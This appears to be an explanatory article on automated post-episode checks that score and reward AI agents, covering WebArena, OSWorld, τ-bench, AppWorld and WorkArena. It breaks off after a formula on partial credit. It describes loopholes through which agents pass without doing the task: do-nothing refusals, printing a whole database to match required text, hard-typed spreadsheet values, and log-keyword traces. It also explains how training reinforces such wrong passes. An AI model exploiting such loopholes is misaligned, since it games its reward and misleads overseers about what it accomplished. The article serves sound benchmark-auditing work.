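# Automated checks as scores and rewards for AI agents: database queries, file tests and URL matching

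## What a post-episode check is and how it serves as both score and reward

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks by operating other software. It reads a web page or screenshot, clicks, types or runs a command, receives the result, and repeats these steps until it issues a command to stop. A post-episode check is a separate, much simpler program that runs after the agent stops and tests whether the agent accomplished the task. The check might query a website's database, open a file, or compare the browser's URL with an expected one. It outputs pass or fail, or sometimes a fraction.

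Researchers average that output over a fixed set of tasks (a benchmark) to get a score for comparing agents. They also give it to a training algorithm as the reward, the number that the algorithm tries to raise. Often the same program produces both the score and the reward. For an early 2026 newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at startups that sell training tasks. They found that laboratories use such tasks for training by reward, for benchmarking, and for producing successful examples that a model then imitates. An employee of one startup estimated that requests for training outnumber requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one.

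### A forum post, from reset to verdict

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents 812 tasks on self-hosted imitations of ordinary websites, including a shop, a code-hosting service and a Reddit-like site with 95 forums and about 127,000 posts. One task asks the agent to post the question "whether I need a car in NYC". The printed instruction leaves the choice of forum to the agent, but the check accepts only a post in the forum called "nyc". For simplicity, assume that the instruction names the forum.

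The attempt begins when the person running the benchmark resets the site by deleting the current copy and starting a new one from a stored image. This takes between a few seconds and a minute. Without the reset, the previous agent's post would still be the newest on the site, and the next agent might pass without doing anything.

The agent then receives the instruction and the current page, chooses an action, and receives the page that results. This continues until the agent issues its stop action, with a written answer if the task calls for one, or reaches a step limit, which Zhou and colleagues set at 30. (They also cut off agents that repeated one action more than three times on the same page, or that produced three invalid actions in a row.) An episode is one attempt, from the fixed starting state to the stop or the limit. The trajectory is the record of what the agent saw, did and answered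 in that episode. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, calls an episode a "trial", a trajectory a "transcript" and a check a "grader", while many papers on computer use call a check a "verifier".

Once the episode is over, a check could look at any of the following:

- The database record. The forum software stores each post, so a query can establish whether a post with the right forum, author and text exists.
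- A saved file. The forum task produces none, but if the instruction were to save a draft of the question as a document, the check would open that document.
- The final URL. A post's address on this site contains the name of its forum.
- The page text. The check can load the new post's page and search it for the question.
- The agent's answer, which here would be a closing message along the lines of "I have posted your question."

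An agent's closing message is poor evidence that it completed the task. Anthropic gives the example of a booking agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked", when what matters is whether the database contains a reservation. Screenshots can also mislead. In *OpenComputer*, a collection of 1,000 desktop tasks with checks, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out that success often depends on file contents, metadata and application settings that a screenshot does not show, so a language model judging from screenshots may accept a result that only looks right. For some tasks, though, the answer is all there is to check. If a user asks when they last bought shampoo, the agent only has to give the correct date.

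WebArena's own check for the forum task finds the address of the latest post, opens that page and extracts the text. The episode passes if the address contains "/f/nyc" and the text contains "a car in NYC". Nothing else affects the result, including any earlier posts the agent made or settings it changed.

### The check as a function

Zhou and colleagues write the check as a reward function

$$r(\mathbf{a}_1^T, \mathbf{s}_1^T),$$

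where $\mathbf{a}_1^T$ is the sequence of actions from the first step to the last step $T$, and $\mathbf{s}_1^T$ is the sequence of states that the website passed through. In the simplest case $r$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Each task $i$ needs its own function $r_i$, since a program that looks for a forum post is no use for a shop order. The success rate on a benchmark of $N$ tasks is then the mean

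$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i(\mathbf{a}^{(i)}, \mathbf{s}^{(i)}),$$

with one episode per task. The best agent in the 2023 experiments, which used GPT-4, had a success rate of 14.41%. In other words, the functions returned 1 on 117 of the 812 tasks.

Some benchmarks allow values in between. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSWorld*, a benchmark of 369 tasks on a real desktop operating system, define a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives at the final step. It is positive when the agent wholly or partly achieves the goal, and also when the agent correctly declares an impossible task impossible. In OpenComputer each task has about seven separate criteria on average, and the reward is the fraction that hold:

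$$R = \frac{N_{\text{pass}}}{N_{\text{total}}}.$$

When a check gives partial credit, the mean reward differs from the share of tasks completed, and the two can rank agents differently. Wei and colleagues report both. GPT-5.4 completed 68.3% of their tasks, with a mean reward of 88.4%. Gemini-3-Flash completed more tasks than the small open model EvoCUA-8B (16.4% against 10.9%) but had a slightly lower mean reward (37.0% against 38.1%). Someone who wants finished work would choose Gemini-3-Flash over EvoCUA-8B, but training on the fractional reward would reinforce behavior like EvoCUA-8B's.

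### From reward to benchmark score

WebArena's baseline agents were off-the-shelf language models with written prompts and no training on the tasks. Zhou and colleagues still called their checks "reward functions", a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. Earlier work on operating software from written instructions had used checks as rewards for this kind of training.

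In *Reinforcement Learning for Mapping Instructions to Actions* (2009), Branavan, Chen and colleagues trained a program to carry out Microsoft's troubleshooting articles on a Windows 2000 machine. If an article explains how to delete a temporary folder, one can run the program's actions and check whether the folder is gone. The researchers wanted to use such checks, instead of human-labelled examples, as the main source of supervision. But verifying completion on Windows was "a challenging system issue in its own right", so they used a proxy. An attempt earned a reward of −1 if, at any sentence of the article, no word matched an object on the screen. They warned that false matches would cause this proxy to miss some wrong attempts. In their other application, a puzzle game, they verified completion directly.

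Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017), in *World of Bits*, moved the approach to the web. They named two main challenges, collecting a large and varied set of tasks, and giving those tasks a well-defined reward and reproducible behavior even though live websites change. Their answer to the changing web was to store the traffic of real sites and replay it offline. The same project produced MiniWoB, a set of small artificial web pages with tasks such as ticking specified boxes or handling an email inbox. Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, extended it into MiniWoB++. In their experiments a successful episode earned +1 and a failed one −1, and they switched off all partial rewards. If $p$ is the success rate, the mean reward is then

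$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot(-1) = 2p - 1,$$

so a success rate of 75% is a mean reward of 0.5. Liu and colleagues make the point themselves: success rate is "a linear scaling of the average reward". The score and the training signal carried the same information.

MiniWoB's pages measured only 160 by 210 pixels. *WebShop* (2022), which introduced a simulated shop for training agents, criticizes MiniWoB for lacking decisions that span several pages. WebArena's contribution was to attach checks of this type to full-sized websites with realistic data.

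### Why checks look at end states

Several earlier datasets instead recorded how a person did the task and compared the agent's actions with the recording. But many routes lead to the same post. An agent can reach the "nyc" forum by using the search box, browsing the list of forums or typing the address, and it can open the submission form before picking the forum. Xie and colleagues object that comparing actions with a recorded demonstration assumes a single solution and wrongly penalizes the alternatives. Anthropic likewise reports that tests requiring particular tool calls in a particular order were too brittle in practice, because agents regularly found valid approaches that the designers had not foreseen.

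A recent case involves the same forum software. WebArena Verified, a corrected edition of WebArena, may confirm a new post by searching the browser's network traffic for a specific form submission and the server's reply. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) presents an agent called Baya that can create the requested post without sending that browser request, so the check misses the post even though it is on the site. Baya's developers therefore kept WebArena's older, outcome-based checks for tasks that had originally used them.

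Some tasks specify how the agent must reach the end state. An illustrative refund task in Anthropic's guide requires the agent to verify the customer's identity, but an agent that skipped this step could still leave the right record in the refunds table. This is a good reason for $r$ to take the whole history as input, even if most checks read only the end. An end-state check can also reject a solution its designer didn't expect. Anthropic describes a flight-booking problem on which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, and so failed the evaluation as written.

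### False verdicts and the two validities

A false positive is a pass for an episode that did not accomplish the task. Suppose the agent is supposed to ask a question in a forum, but it posts the statement "Nobody needs a car in NYC" in the right forum instead. WebArena's check passes the episode because the address and the phrase both match, even though the agent didn't ask the question.

A false negative occurs when the check fails an episode that accomplished the task. For example, if an agent posts a good question, "Do I need a car in New York City?", a check that looks for the letters "NYC" will fail it. Real cases are similar. *AgentOccam* (2024), which introduced another web agent, documents a WebArena task to post a meeting notice, where the check required "Dec 15th" and rejected "December 15th". The agent's developers rewrote the check to accept both.

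Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, distinguish two conditions for a trustworthy score. One is outcome validity, which means the check passes exactly those episodes in which the agent accomplished the task. The forum check lacks outcome validity because it wrongly accepts the statement about cars and wrongly rejects the question about New York City.

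Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being measured. If the forum site opened on a submission form with the forum and question already filled in, an agent could publish the post with one click. The check would be right to pass it, but the score would be very weak evidence that the agent can find a forum and write to it. A task is also invalid if even a capable agent cannot finish it, for instance because the site refuses further posts from an account that has posted too often. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which rate limits on WebArena's sites prevented agents from completing tasks.

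Even a perfect check gives a misleading score if the task is invalid. In τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the correct outcome is to leave the booking unchanged. An agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks and beat an agent built on GPT-4o. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten benchmarks and found flaws in outcome validity in seven and flaws in task validity in seven.

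### How a wrong verdict becomes training

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, because the algorithm treats it as a rule that gives each possible action a probability. The policy attempts a task, the check scores the attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to raise the expected reward. In the simple version that Branavan and colleagues used, the adjustment after an episode with history $h$ is

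$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + r(h)\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the direction that makes the actions just taken more probable. (In practice a small constant scales the step.) A reward of 1 moves the parameters along $\Delta$, a reward of 0 leaves them where they are, and a negative reward moves them the other way. The task's purpose enters this formula only through $r$. When the check passes "Nobody needs a car in NYC", the algorithm therefore makes that post more likely next time, just as it would for a real question. When the check fails the question about New York City, the correct behavior earns nothing, and methods that compare several attempts at one task, such as GRPO, will push the policy away from it if other attempts pass.

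The same flaw can therefore do more damage in training than in a benchmark. A benchmark run adds any wrong passes to the agent's score, but a training run applies the flawed check repeatedly, and each wrong pass makes the next one more likely. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) warns that wrong verdicts compound, "corrupting both benchmarks and training data". Getting a high reward without doing what the task's author intended is usually called reward hacking, and the people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently put resistance to it first among the qualities of a good training task. One of them said that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved".

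## Checking records in a database

Orders, bookings, refunds and support tickets are records in a database. When an agent's task is to create or change such a record, the most direct check reads the record after the episode and compares it with what should be there. The procedure has four steps:

1. Restore the database to a known state, usually by loading a saved copy.
2. Run the episode.
3. Read the records, either with a query to the database or through the application's programming interface (API), the set of commands it offers to other programs.
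4. Compare the records with the expected result.

An API is often easier to use than a database query, but it may leave out archived or cancelled records that a query would return. With either method, it helps to keep the saved copy from step 1, because some errors are visible only when comparing the database before and after the episode.

### A worked example

Suppose that Ana asks an agent to order two blue mugs for her office. The shop keeps its orders in a table called order_lines, which has two rows before the episode:

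| line | customer | item | quantity | address | placed_at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 501 | ana | kettle | 1 | home | 2 March, 10:14:00 |
| 502 | ben | blue mug | 4 | home | 3 March, 16:40:25 |

A correct episode might add line 503, with two blue mugs for Ana at the office address. A simple check counts the rows that fit this description and passes the episode if there is at least one:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM order_lines
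WHERE customer = 'ana' AND item = 'blue mug'
  AND quantity = 2 AND address = 'office';
```

The count is 0 at the start, so an agent that does nothing fails. But the check can easily give the wrong result. If the page loads slowly and the agent clicks "Place order" twice, Ana pays for four mugs and the check still passes. Requiring a count of exactly 1 would catch this, but not an extra order for three mugs. The check also passes if the agent orders Ana's mugs but also deletes Ben's order by mistake, because the query reads only Ana's rows. It can also fail an agent that orders correctly. If the agent puts one mug in the basket twice, the shop may store two lines of one mug each. Ana gets what she asked for, but the check fails because no row has a quantity of 2.

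One alternative is to record the table after a correct episode and require every later episode to end with an identical table. This catches the duplicate order and the deletion, but it also fails nearly every correct episode because the time in placed_at differs from the recorded one.

A better check uses the saved copy of the table, here called order_lines_before:

```sql
-- rows added during the episode
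SELECT customer, item, address, SUM(quantity)
FROM order_lines
WHERE line NOT IN (SELECT line FROM order_lines_before)
GROUP BY customer, item, address;

-- rows deleted or altered during the episode
SELECT * FROM order_lines_before
EXCEPT
SELECT * FROM order_lines;
```

The episode passes if the first query returns exactly one row (Ana, blue mug, office, 2) and the second returns nothing. Adding up the quantities gives 4 for the duplicate order and 2 for the split one, so the check treats both correctly. It ignores the line numbers and times of new rows. The three checks give these verdicts:

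| End state | Correct verdict | At least one matching row | Table identical to the recording | Before-and-after check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right order, placed at a different time | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Right order placed twice | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Right order, but Ben's order deleted | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Two lines of one mug each | pass | fail | fail | pass |

The identical-table check gets two of the four right only because it fails all four. Leaving the timestamp out of the comparison, or running the shop with a fixed clock, would correct its result in the first row. Leaving out a time is safe only when the time isn't part of the task. A check on a flight booking, for example, has to compare the departure date. The before-and-after check covers only one table, so it would miss the agent overwriting Ana's saved home address. Catching that would require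 comparing the address table too.

### Whole-database comparison and named conditions

Most database checks follow one of two designs. Let $s_T$ be the database at the end of the episode. A whole-database comparison passes the episode if $s_T$ equals a reference end state $s^*$. The alternative is to test a few named conditions $c_1, \dots, c_k$, each of which is 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't:

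$$r_{\text{whole}} = \mathbf{1}[s_T = s^*], \qquad r_{\text{named}} = \prod_{j=1}^{k} c_j(s_T).$$

Comparing the whole database with a reference is prone to false negatives because it accepts only one final state, so any other valid outcome fails. If the author recorded the wrong reference, every correct episode fails, and an agent can pass only by reproducing the mistake. Checking named conditions is prone to false positives because it accepts any state that meets them, even one with damage that no condition covers. It can also produce false negatives when a condition is too narrow, as "quantity = 2" was.

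Zhu and colleagues give three criteria for a check that compares states. The reference should cover every end state that success can produce. The comparison should include data that the agent had no reason to touch. The required state should be complex enough that a trivial change, or no change, is unlikely to produce it. In their assessment, neither WebArena nor OSWorld meets the second criterion, so an agent could do extra harm in either benchmark and still pass.

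Some benchmarks compare differences instead of whole states, as the mug check does. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) reviews several computer-use benchmarks, including REAL-bench, which runs on replicas of sites such as Airbnb and Gmail. REAL-bench checks how the site's state changed if a task requires an action, but uses a model judge if the task only involves finding information, since looking something up may not change any relevant record.

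### Checks for unwanted side effects

AppWorld is a benchmark in which agents operate simplified versions of nine everyday applications, including Gmail, Venmo and Spotify, by writing programs that call their APIs. *ProST* (2025), a paper on training small language models as agents, reports that the benchmark has 750 tasks. An average task involves 1.8 applications, 9.8 API calls and about 50 lines of code. After the episode, AppWorld tests the final database against several handwritten assertions, all of which must hold. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) says these tests cover both task completion and unintended changes.

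If the task is to pay a friend back $20, a completion test checks for a new $20 payment to that friend. Side-effect tests would also check that the agent made no other payments, didn't change the contact list, and sent no email. These tests matter more for an agent that writes programs than for one that clicks, because a loop with a wrong condition can change hundreds of records in one step.

An author can keep such tests short by listing the tables or columns that a correct agent may change and requiring everything else to match the saved copy. But applications also change records as a side effect of normal use. Opening an email marks it as read, logging in updates a last-login time, and viewing a product may add it to a browsing history. A check that forbids these changes will fail correct work. To find them before testing any agent, the author can run a few correct solutions that take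 different routes and inspect what changed in the database.

### τ-bench: refusals, printed databases and wrong references

τ-bench relies on whole-database comparison, and its history shows most of the errors that this design invites. The agent plays a customer-service representative. It chats with a customer, whom a language model simulates, and calls tools that read or write the company's records. It also has to follow a written policy, which for instance forbids changes to basic economy tickets. The airline part has 50 tasks and the retail part 115. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, give the airline database as 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations.

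Each task has a reference solution, a list of tool calls that produces the reference end state $s^*$. Some tasks also require the agent's messages to contain a certain text. The reward is therefore

$$r = \mathbf{1}[s_T = s^*] \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{the messages contain the required text}],$$

where the second factor is 1 if the task requires no text. Exact comparison is more reasonable here than in the mug example. The customer's instructions are supposed to leave only one correct outcome, and the database changes only through the tools.

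Requests that the agent should refuse make up 38% of the airline tasks (19 of 50) and 6% of the retail tasks. In slides for a talk, *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu gives the example of a customer who wants to cancel a ticket and get a refund. A competent agent looks up the ticket, finds that it is non-refundable and declines. The reference end state is therefore the same as the starting state, so an agent that never looks anything up or answers the customer also passes. This do-nothing agent scored 38% on the airline tasks, more than the 35% scored by o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model.

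Whether such a pass is a false positive depends on what the task requires. If the agent only has to leave the booking alone, the check is right and the task is too easy. If the agent must also tell the customer why the refund is impossible, the check is missing a condition. Either way, the score is hard to interpret. An agent that scores 50% on the airline tasks has passed 25 of them, but as few as six of those may be among the 31 tasks that require some action.

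The text requirement was also weak because the check only tested whether the agent's messages contained the required text. On a few tasks, that text was a trivial string such as "4" or was copied from the database, so an agent that printed the whole database passed. Printing the database added 2 percentage points to the trivial agent's score on the airline tasks and 3.6 on retail, bringing its scores to 40% and 9.6%.

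Wrong references, by contrast, lowered scores. In *SABER*, written for Amazon, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed every airline and retail task and estimated that errors in the data capped airline scores at about 70% and retail scores at about 92%. In one retail task, the reference exchanged an item for an identical one, although the policy requires a different option. In an airline task, the reference issued a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allows this only after a change or cancellation, which the customer didn't want, so an agent that correctly changed nothing failed.

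They also found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions lacked necessary detail. In one case the simulated customer asked to pay with "the credit card" while having two cards on file, and the check accepted only one of them. This is another case of a check rejecting a second valid outcome, and here an agent can also pass by guessing the right card.

Zhu and colleagues had earlier given τ-bench full marks for verified references and for covering all successful end states. They based the first mark on the τ-bench paper's own account of its manual verification. Cuadron and colleagues' task-by-task review is stronger evidence on this point, and it suggests that an auditor has to work through the tasks instead of relying on a paper's account of how they were checked.

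Correcting the tasks changed the scores a good deal. These are percentages of tasks passed, averaged over three runs, for the models without the extra safeguards that Cuadron and colleagues also propose:

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3 | 78.9 | 77.1 | 81.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3 | 72.1 | 73.3 | 82.3 |
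| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3 | 58.5 | 64.3 | 66.9 |

After the corrections, GPT-5 went from last to first on the 50 airline tasks, gaining 34 points, equivalent to about 17 tasks. That gain is too large to be mostly noise, although the original gaps between the models were small enough to be. The corrections also clarified the customers' instructions, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the wrong references.

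The same paper reports that failures on τ-bench come mainly from actions that write to the database. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each write above or below the reference count was associated with 96% lower odds of success, compared with 19% for each read. Some of this difference comes from the design of the check, because an unnecessary read leaves the database unchanged, while an unnecessary write usually makes it differ from $s^*$.

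### What later versions of τ-bench changed

τ²-bench appeared in June 2025 and kept the database comparison for the airline and retail tasks. Cuadron and colleagues point out that the faulty tasks carried over with it. What it added was a telecom part with a different kind of check. The customer now has a simulated phone with its own records, and the agent has to guide the customer through repairs such as switching off airplane mode. Barres and colleagues grade these tasks only by named conditions on the final state, for example that the phone's service status is "connected".

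Each telecom task combines small parts, and each part has functions that create a fault, repair it and test for the repair. This made it possible to verify every task automatically by checking that all conditions hold after the full repair and that the task still counts as unsolved before the last repair step. The second check rules out the refusal problem, since an agent that does nothing leaves the fault in place. It does not protect against side effects. If the only condition is the service status, an agent passes even if it restores the connection and also moves the customer to a more expensive plan.

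τ²-bench also lets authors combine the database comparison with other criteria, including conditions on the conversation written in ordinary language and a requirement that the trajectory contain the reference tool calls. An author could use these to demand that an agent look up a ticket and explain a refusal. Merely correcting a reference can't achieve this, because the right end state for a refused request is still an unchanged database.

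Sierra, which maintains the main benchmark, added the Amazon corrections in March 2026. Its announcement, *τ³-Bench*, credits the Amazon audit and contributions from Anthropic and others. The new version fixes wrong expected actions and ambiguities in the airline, retail and telecom tasks, and tightens the criteria. New banking tasks also check database updates, such as whether the agent opened a dispute or froze a card. GPT-5.2, the best model Sierra tested, succeeded on about 25% of the banking tasks.

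Princeton HAL's public leaderboard removes faulty airline tasks instead of repairing them, leaving 26 of the original 50. The reasons given on its *Benchmark* page include values of the wrong data type in the answer key, wrong passenger details, and requests that were impossible because they referred to past dates. Removing tasks is quick and avoids disputes over the right answer, but with only 26 tasks, each one counts for almost four percentage points of the score.

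*When Interfaces Speak* introduces UI-TAU Bench, which has 1,000 tasks in ten domains and still compares whole databases, requiring the final database to match the expected one exactly. A second annotator checks each of the agent's tools against the domain's rules and the change it makes to the database. The benchmark includes only tools that both annotators consider correct.

### A log entry in place of an effect

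A check can also be wrong because it looks for signs of what the agent attempted instead of the result. CVE-Bench measures whether agents can exploit security flaws in web applications. For one type of attack, its check searched the database's log for a keyword, which appeared there whenever the agent's request contained it, even if the database never ran the corresponding command. Zhu and colleagues found that this inflated results by 32.5%. Another check treated contact with a certain server as evidence that the agent had tricked the application into contacting it, but agents could reach the server directly. Success rates fell by 10% after the developers blocked direct access.

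In the mug example, the equivalent check would search the web server's log for a click on "Place order", and it would pass an agent whose payment the shop had declined. Trace checks can also fail correct work, as when WebArena Verified looked for a particular browser request and missed posts that Baya had created by another route. Checking the effect, such as whether the order exists or the post is on the site, avoids both errors. A trace is the right evidence only when the task requires a step that leaves no record, such as looking up a ticket before refusing to refund it.

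### WorkArena's checks on ServiceNow

The databases in τ-bench and AppWorld are small imitations that the benchmark developers control completely. *WorkArena* (Drouin, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) instead checks records in ServiceNow, a commercial platform that companies use for office work such as IT support and ordering equipment. It has 33 types of task, which templates expand into 19,912 instances. Fourteen of the types end in a database record. In five of these, the agent fills in a form with 1 to 26 fields, for instance to create a user profile. The check queries the database for the entries the agent created and compares their values with the expected ones. In the other nine, the agent orders from a catalog, and the check tests whether the order contains the right items, quantities and specifications. Checks for the remaining types use the state of the page, the agent's location or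 login, or its written answer.

These named conditions are nearly as strict as an exact comparison because each instruction spells out every value the agent has to enter. This largely rules out a second valid outcome, but it makes the requests more explicit than most people would write to a colleague.

Every task in WorkArena has up to four functions. The function setup() creates the records that the task needs, and teardown() cleans up afterwards. The function validate() checks the agent's work and returns a reward, an optional message to the agent, and a flag that ends the task. It can therefore run during an episode as well as after it, and can warn the agent about problems such as an empty mandatory field. An optional function, cheat(), solves the task with a fixed script. If validate() rejects the result of cheat(), either the task or the check is broken. Drouin and colleagues also use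 these scripts to find tasks that stop working after ServiceNow updates its product. *WorkArena++* (2024), a harder successor, extends the same mechanism to longer tasks.

Step 1 of the procedure is the weak point. The agents work on real ServiceNow installations hosted by the company, and *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* notes that these offer no snapshots and can't be reset to exactly the same state. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) reports that WorkArena's design prevents agents running in parallel from interfering with one another. But without a snapshot, it is hard to compare the whole database before and after a run, and a query for the entries an agent created can't detect whether the agent also altered or deleted someone else's entries.

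## Checking files, machine settings and code

Desktop programs store their state in different places, rarely in one database that a check can query. A spreadsheet program writes its results to a file, a browser keeps cookies and settings in a profile folder, and some settings exist only in memory until the program closes. A check on desktop work therefore has to find the right state before it can compare anything. A check on code can instead run the code and test what it does.

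### How OSWorld grades a desktop task

OSWorld runs each task in a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose complete state the benchmark can store and restore. It therefore avoids the reset problem that WorkArena has with ServiceNow. A configuration file for each task lists the stored state to start from, the files and programs to open, and the functions that produce the verdict. Xie and colleagues use one function, the getter, to fetch the evidence and another, the evaluator, to judge it. Grading goes as follows:

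1. The agent issues DONE, issues FAIL to declare the task impossible, or runs out of steps.
2. The benchmark runs any clean-up commands the task needs, such as bringing a window to the front and saving its document.
3. The getter copies a file, a setting or the contents of a window out of the virtual machine. If the task has a reference file, the benchmark fetches that too.
4. The evaluator compares the two and returns a number between 0 and 1.

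If the task is to delete Amazon's cookies, for example, the getter retrieves the browser's cookies and the evaluator checks whether any belong to Amazon. To write some getters, Xie and colleagues had to open debugging ports in Chrome and the media player VLC, write extensions for the code editor VS Code, and use reverse-engineering tools to decrypt account information in the email program Thunderbird. For facts that change, such as a researcher's citation count, the getter looks up the value at grading time. The 369 tasks needed 134 different evaluation functions, and writing and testing the evaluation for one task took about two hours.

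Thirty of the 369 tasks are impossible, usually because the program lacks the feature the user asks for. An agent that always issued FAIL immediately would pass all thirty and score 8.1%, while the best agent in the original experiments scored 12.24%.

### One spreadsheet, several verdicts

Wei and colleagues include a task in OpenComputer in which the agent opens a workbook, commissions.xlsx, and calculates the commission on 20 sales. The rate is 10% for sales above 20,000, 8% for sales of at least 10,000, and 5% for the rest. Suppose that the first sale is 12,345.67. The commission is 987.6536, but the author of the reference rounded to cents and recorded 987.65. A simple check could read the 20 amounts in column E like this:

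```python
from openpyxl import load_workbook

def check(path, reference):
    sheet = load_workbook(path, data_only=True)["Sales"]
    return all(abs(sheet.cell(row, 5).value - reference[row]) <= 0.01
               for row in range(2, 22))
```

The tolerance of 0.01 lets the check pass an agent whose formula gives the more precise 987.6536, which exact equality would reject. A tolerance of 1 would also pass an agent that rounded every commission to a whole number.

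If the agent fills in the column but doesn't save, the check reads the old file and fails the episode, even though the screen shows the right numbers. OSWorld can save the document in its clean-up step, and OpenComputer's harness attempts a final save where a task depends on it. This prevents false negatives when the user only cares about the contents. But the instruction for this task includes saving the workbook, so an automatic save would pass an agent that forgot to, even though the same mistake could lose a real user's work.

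The file format can also affect whether the check passes. If an agent saves the result as commissions.ods, in LibreOffice's own format, the check opens the unchanged .xlsx file and fails the episode. That is fair if the instruction names the file to save, but it is a false negative if the instruction only asks for a finished spreadsheet.

A less obvious failure affects agents that edit the workbook with a script. The Python package openpyxl writes formulas into cells but doesn't calculate them, and the check above reads only stored results. The check would find an empty value in every cell and crash, and a harness that treats a crash as a fail would reject a correct workbook. Opening and saving the file in LibreOffice before the check would fill in the results. This case is realistic, since Epoch AI found many models using packages such as openpyxl for spreadsheet tasks when it reviewed OSWorld.

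Comparing the whole file with the reference byte by byte would fail nearly every agent, because an .xlsx file usually includes metadata such as the time of the last change. The identical-table check on the mug order has the same problem.

An agent could also type 987.65 into the cell as a plain number. The check would pass, but the commission would no longer update when the sales figure changed. OpenComputer's own checks for this task therefore inspect some formulas as well as values. For example, the formula in E2 must refer to both the sale in C2 and the rate in D2. This catches typed-in numbers, but it would also reject a formula that works out the rate inside E2 and gives the same amount.

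### How OSWorld's checks decayed

A check on a local spreadsheet can stay valid for as long as the virtual machine stays the same. Many of OSWorld's browser tasks, however, ran on live websites, and their checks found evidence by an element's class name or position on the page. Zhu and colleagues examined the 46 tasks in the Chrome section and found that changes to the sites' layouts, addresses and features had broken 13 of them. They report that this lowered the measured score of UI-TARS, then the best open-source agent on OSWorld, by 28 percentage points in that section.

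Thirteen out of 46 is 28%, so UI-TARS could have lost 28 points only if it would otherwise have passed all 13 broken tasks. It seems safer to treat 28 points as an upper bound. Across all 369 tasks, the same 13 could lower an agent's score by at most 3.5 points.

The benchmark's maintainers released a repaired version in July 2025. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports that roughly ten people spent about two months working through more than 300 pieces of feedback, much of it from AI companies. The maintainers had already spent over 400 hours on checking before the original release, and they concluded that "providing reliable rewards consumes more human resources than we imagined".

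They mostly changed the evaluators rather than the instructions, to keep scores comparable. Some checks that had read a page's HTML now read its URL, and booking tasks accept dates further ahead. Other changes allowed for more than one valid result. One task is to join two CSV files, with no instructions about their header rows, so the check now accepts any reasonable way of handling them. Another is to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document. Selecting both paragraphs together also changes the empty line between them, while selecting them one at a time doesn't, and either result should pass.

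Some failures came from the setup. One task asks the agent to insert a screenshot at the user's cursor. The benchmark positions the cursor by pressing the down key eight times, but if LibreOffice hadn't finished loading, the agent started with the cursor in the wrong place. The new version waits for the program to open.

OSWorld-Verified still has errors. Epoch AI judged that about 10% of tasks had serious errors and that about 10% relied on live data from the internet. One check is too strict. The user asks for rental cars from the 10th to the 11th, but the check also requires both times to be noon. Another check is too lax. A user asks the agent to zoom out a little on a spreadsheet at 260%, but the check accepts any lower zoom level, including an unreadable 10%. Epoch AI also found that the maintainers had changed about 10% of the instructions since the July 2025 release, so OSWorld scores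 from different months may come from somewhat different tests.

Dong, Ma and colleagues (*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, 2026) reviewed 57 episodes that OSWorld-Verified had scored as failures. In eight of them (14%), the agent had accomplished the task. Two more failed because of faults in the benchmark, such as a task that asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine with no battery. With so few episodes, the true share of false negatives among failures could plausibly range from 7% to 25%. The sample contained no passes, so it can't be used to estimate how often the checks pass an agent that hasn't done the task.

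### What OSWorld 2.0 changed

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) replaces the tasks as well as the checks. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original. In one, the agent files an expense claim using receipts, emails, bank records and an earlier report, and a new email may arrive partway through and change what it should claim. The benchmark hosts its own versions of 31 web services, including email, banking and team chat. Hosting them removes the main cause of decay and gives the checks direct access to each site's state.

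An average task has 27.25 checkpoints, all of which test the final state. Most are functional checks on files and application state. A model judges the rest, such as whether the tone of an email is appropriate, using yes-or-no checklists that the developers first tested on labeled examples. Its verdicts make up 11.53% of the total score and at most half of the score for any one task.

The developers looked for checkers that accepted wrong solutions or marked down correct ones, for instance over harmless differences in formatting. A coding agent wrote tests for each checker, two people completed each task independently, and several strong agents attempted it. In one loophole the developers describe, a task asks for the shortest walking route, but an agent can pass with a driving route if the check looks only at the stops along the way. For some tasks they added separate checks for unwanted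 side effects, which Zhu and colleagues had found missing from the original OSWorld.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified but completed only 20.6% of the new tasks, the best result in the paper. Its average partial score was 54.8%.

### Partial credit and all-or-nothing grading

The gap between 20.6% and 54.8% comes from the grading rule. Suppose a task has $k$ conditions and the agent meets each one independently with probability $q$. The expected partial and all-or-nothing scores are

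$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{partial}}] = q, \qquad \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{all}}] = q^k.$$

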